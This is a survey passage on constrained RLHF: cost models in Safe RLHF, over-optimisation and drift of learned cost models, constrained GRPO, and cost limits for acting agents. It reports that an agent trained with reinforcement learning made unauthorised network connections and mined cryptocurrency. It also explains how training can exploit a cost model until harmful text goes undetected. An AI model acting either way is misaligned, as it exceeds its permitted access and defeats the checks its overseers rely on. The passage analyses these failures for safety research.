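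The cost model gives each response $y$ a number $C(y)$. It is trained on the rankings to score the more harmful of two responses higher, and on the safety labels to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. $1/(1+e^{-C(y)})$ is roughly the predicted probability that a worker would label the response harmful.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this too difficult to enforce, so they limited the average cost and used PPO with an adjustable multiplier. But the average is hard to interpret. If every response has a cost of −1, each has about a 27% chance of being labelled harmful. If 90% of responses have a cost of −3 and the rest have a cost of 17, the average is also −1, but about 14% would be labelled harmful, and most of those would be extreme.

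The team started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it over three rounds. In each round, they collected labels on the latest model's responses, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model under the cost limit. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers, which is called red-teaming. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose.

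That is a large improvement, but it reflects the whole procedure, including the new labels and the targeted prompts. A comparison with fixed penalties is better evidence that the adjustable multiplier helps. The team tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and in GPT-4's evaluations none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did. All of these experiments used single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

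### Drift away from the cost model's training data

As training changes the language model, it writes text unlike the examples that people labelled. The same problem affects reward models, where researchers call it over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and training a second reward model on its labels. Past some point, raising the second model's score can lower the gold score, because the language model moves towards text that the second model overrates. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes over-optimisation to distributional shift and uncertainty in the reward.

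The danger of using a cost model is that it may underestimate the cost of some harmful text. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are harmless, 9% are harmful in a familiar style, and 1% are harmful in a style missing from the labelled data. The cost model gives the familiar harmful responses a cost of 3 and all other responses a cost of −3. Both kinds of harmful response earn 1 more reward than harmless ones. RLHF usually also penalises KL divergence from the original model, with a weight $\beta$. If the cost multiplier is 1, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp((\text{reward} - \text{cost})/\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training change the model more.

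| $\beta$ | Responses with a positive measured cost | Responses that are actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | under 0.001% | 7.6% |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 38% |

Mild training removes most of the harm, but stronger training brings it back in a form the cost model can't detect, while the measured cost keeps improving. A higher multiplier wouldn't help, because the cost model scores unfamiliar harmful responses the same as harmless ones.

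A robot's cost critic can make the same kind of error, but when the robot has an accident, the recorded cost corrects the critic. A fixed cost model gives the same wrong score however often the language model writes the harmful text, and only new human labels can correct it. This is the main reason for repeated rounds of data collection. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues formally that a reward model should be robust to the policy that will train on it, which leads to retraining the reward model on all the human data collected so far.

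Safe RLHF's cost models show some signs of this difficulty. They classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the second and third. The test data changed between rounds, so the drop doesn't directly measure drift. It could be explained by the remaining harm being less obvious and the red-teaming prompts being harder to judge.

An error rate of 14% is also large compared with the remaining rate of harmful responses. Suppose the cost model misclassifies 14% of harmful and 14% of harmless responses. Among 1,000 responses of which 25 are harmful, it would flag about 158, and about 137 of those would be false alarms. A change in the measured rate may then come more from the cost model's mistakes than from the language model's behaviour.

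Human labels on the final model's responses are much better evidence of safety than a falling cost score, because training against a score will normally lower it whether or not the text gets safer. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper in the same line of work, shows the distribution of a static cost model's scores before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) rightly objects that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence. But if a learned cost model defines the constraint, the guarantee covers only that model's scores, and the responses may still be unsafe.

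### Using constraints against over-optimisation

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use constraints to stop training from pushing a learned score too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday dialogues. The reward came from two automatic scores, one for similarity to a human's reply and one for matching the reply's intent. In place of human evaluation, they used an average of other text-quality measures. As training raised either score, this average improved at first and then got worse. They call the turning point a proxy point, and its position changed when they considered the two scores together.

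The best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. The constraint multipliers can become negative, which pushes a score back down if it goes too high. This method beat PPO with fixed weights, even though choosing those weights took ten runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

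A version that maximised both scores subject to upper limits, the closest counterpart to an ordinary cost limit, performed worse. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation. The broader problem is that finding a proxy point requires some access to the true evaluation, and learned scores are used because that evaluation is expensive. Their method of searching for the thresholds within a single run still queries the true evaluation.

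Later work applies the idea to larger learned components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a reward model based on a language model, and finds the threshold by comparison with a gold model. *IR$^3$* (2026) separates a learned reward into a "clean" part and a part that rewards exploits. One of its four remedies uses a multiplier to keep the exploit-rewarding part under a ceiling, but this remedy can only restrain exploits that the separation has identified.

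A practical way to check a cost model during training is to have people label a random sample of current responses at regular intervals, and to pause training when the harm rate they find differs from the cost model's estimate. If the harm rate is 2.5%, 1,000 labels give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

### Asking people at every update

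Two methods from 2026 use human judgments of the current policy's outputs at every update instead of learned reward and cost models. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) have judges compare pairs of outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and assess single outputs for harmlessness. Their method assumes a known formula for how differences in quality affect the judges' votes, and inverts it to recover the differences from the votes.

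They state the constraint as a minimum level of harmlessness, $b$. If $V_g(\pi_t)$ is the expected discounted harmlessness of the policy at update $t$, they prove for their first algorithm that the expected value of

$$\max\left(0,\; b - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} V_g(\pi_t)\right)$$

is at most a constant times the sum of three error terms. The first shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of updates. The second comes from having only $M$ judges per question and shrinks roughly as $M^{-1/2}$. The third comes from cutting outputs off at length $H$ and shrinks as $\gamma^H$. The guarantee is global, in that the average reward also approaches the best achievable under the constraint. But it limits only weak violation, so any single policy may be unsafe.

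This algorithm needs comparisons for every combination of state and action. That was feasible in the team's test, which had 10 states, 4 actions and simulated judges, but it is infeasible for a language model. A second algorithm avoids this by comparing the policy with a slightly perturbed copy, but the first error term then shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates instead of four times as many.

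Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to keep every policy safe, including the perturbed copies that collect data. For each constraint, their method adds $\eta \log(\text{margin})$ to the helpfulness objective, where the margin is how far the policy is above the required harmlessness. The logarithm falls steeply as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The method also uses a deliberately low estimate of the margin and shortens each step so that no margin can lose more than half its value and cross zero. A margin of 0.2, for example, can fall no lower than 0.1 in one step.

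The proof assumes that:

- training starts from a model known to meet every constraint with some margin;
- the judges' votes follow a known formula;
- there are known bounds on how quickly the policy's behaviour can change with its parameters;
- near any boundary, some change to the parameters improves every constraint that is close to its limit.

Under these assumptions, every policy is safe with high probability. "Safe" here means harmless on average, so a safe policy can still produce a harmful response.

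The team tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, but froze the model and trained only an eight-parameter adapter. With the team's method, the estimated safety margin never fell below 0.025 over 300 updates and three seeds. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm violated the constraint in 43.5% of its updates. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.94 with that algorithm and to 2.74 with the team's method. This is decent evidence that small, pessimistic steps prevent violations during training.

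The judges in this test were simulated, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. With 256 judges per question, the run needed about 157 million judgements. The theoretical number grows roughly as

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $d$ the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term doesn't depend on $d$. But $d^5$ is already about 33,000 for eight parameters, so the second term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and for a million parameters $d^5$ is $10^{30}$. Nobody could collect that many human judgements, and using a learned judge instead brings back the drift problem that these methods were meant to avoid.

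### Cost limits in current training algorithms

Many current systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it needs no critic. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this division interferes with a multiplier.

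Suppose a group has eight responses with equal rewards, and only one of them has a cost, which is 1. If the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward before standardising, the costly response always gets an advantage of −2.65, whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 10. In other groups, rewards can vary so widely that the cost has little effect on the advantage. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and the cost separately and then multiply the cost by $\lambda$, which makes the penalty proportional to $\lambda$.

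Separate standardisation removes the severity of a rare harm from the policy update. If one response in a group of eight has a cost and the others have none, its standardised cost is 2.65 whether the original cost was 1 or 100. This doesn't matter for the yes-or-no costs in their experiments. Groups this small will also usually contain no example of a rare harm.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's route, with a target of 99% compliance with three driving rules. The table shows the results on difficult real scenes.

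| Method | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined before standardising | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% |

Separate standardisation clearly helped on the second rule, but no method met all three targets. With separate standardisation, compliance was only 83–90% on synthetic scenes that test whether the planner can correct its course. These figures show that a limit imposed in training may not hold elsewhere, but they don't measure how often the policies broke the rules during training.

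Cost limits don't seem to be standard practice in large-scale training. Girgis and colleagues write that approaches with several aims, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, typically reduce those aims to a single reward. Moskovitz and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google DeepMind, experimented on GPT-2, which isn't evidence that the company uses cost limits in its products. The language-model tests by Dai, Girgis, Chen and their respective colleagues used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

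### Agents that act while they learn

Once a language model can run commands, make purchases or call people, a violation during training can do real harm. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, an agent called ROME made unauthorised network connections through its tools and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. The team learned of the problem from security monitoring, not from the training curves. A cost limit would have discouraged this behaviour only if someone had anticipated it and assigned it a cost, so restricting what the agent can access is at least as important.

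Several 2026 projects apply cost limits to agents. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses constrained GRPO for simulated clinical decisions, with separate limits on safety and on the cost of diagnosis. Because the method gives no hard guarantee, the paper reports the resulting safety levels directly. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-control models inside a learned simulation, where collisions do no damage but the cost is only as accurate as the simulation. *CAPO* (2026) keeps the agent's parameters fixed and trains a second model to rewrite the agent's instructions, with multipliers on excess tool use and on requests for human help. Limiting these requests saves people time but could discourage an agent from asking before a risky step.

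Fixed penalties are a simpler alternative. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) adds a safety score between 0 and 3 to a score for correct formatting, then subtracts a penalty for length. One point of safety therefore offsets 400 tokens of excess length, a trade-off that a separate cost limit would avoid.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) also uses a fixed penalty, but applies it to specific actions that a program can check, such as deleting files or calling someone outside business hours. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. Its success rate was about 10% in one case and 12% in the other, a difference within the noise. When Li and Shi trained agents with the penalty but no reward for success, the agents stopped completing tasks in every run.

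Hand-written rules of this kind don't drift the way a learned cost model does, because a rule about deleted files applies in the same way however the agent's writing style changes. But they miss any harm that nobody wrote a rule for. Li and Shi intend their method for an agent that learns from real phone calls, which it can't take back, although they tested it on substitute tasks. In such live use, the violations of every intermediate policy count, as they do for a robot. An earlier paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022), compared constrained methods for a self-learning assistant in offline experiments, which is a sensible first step before letting updates reach users.
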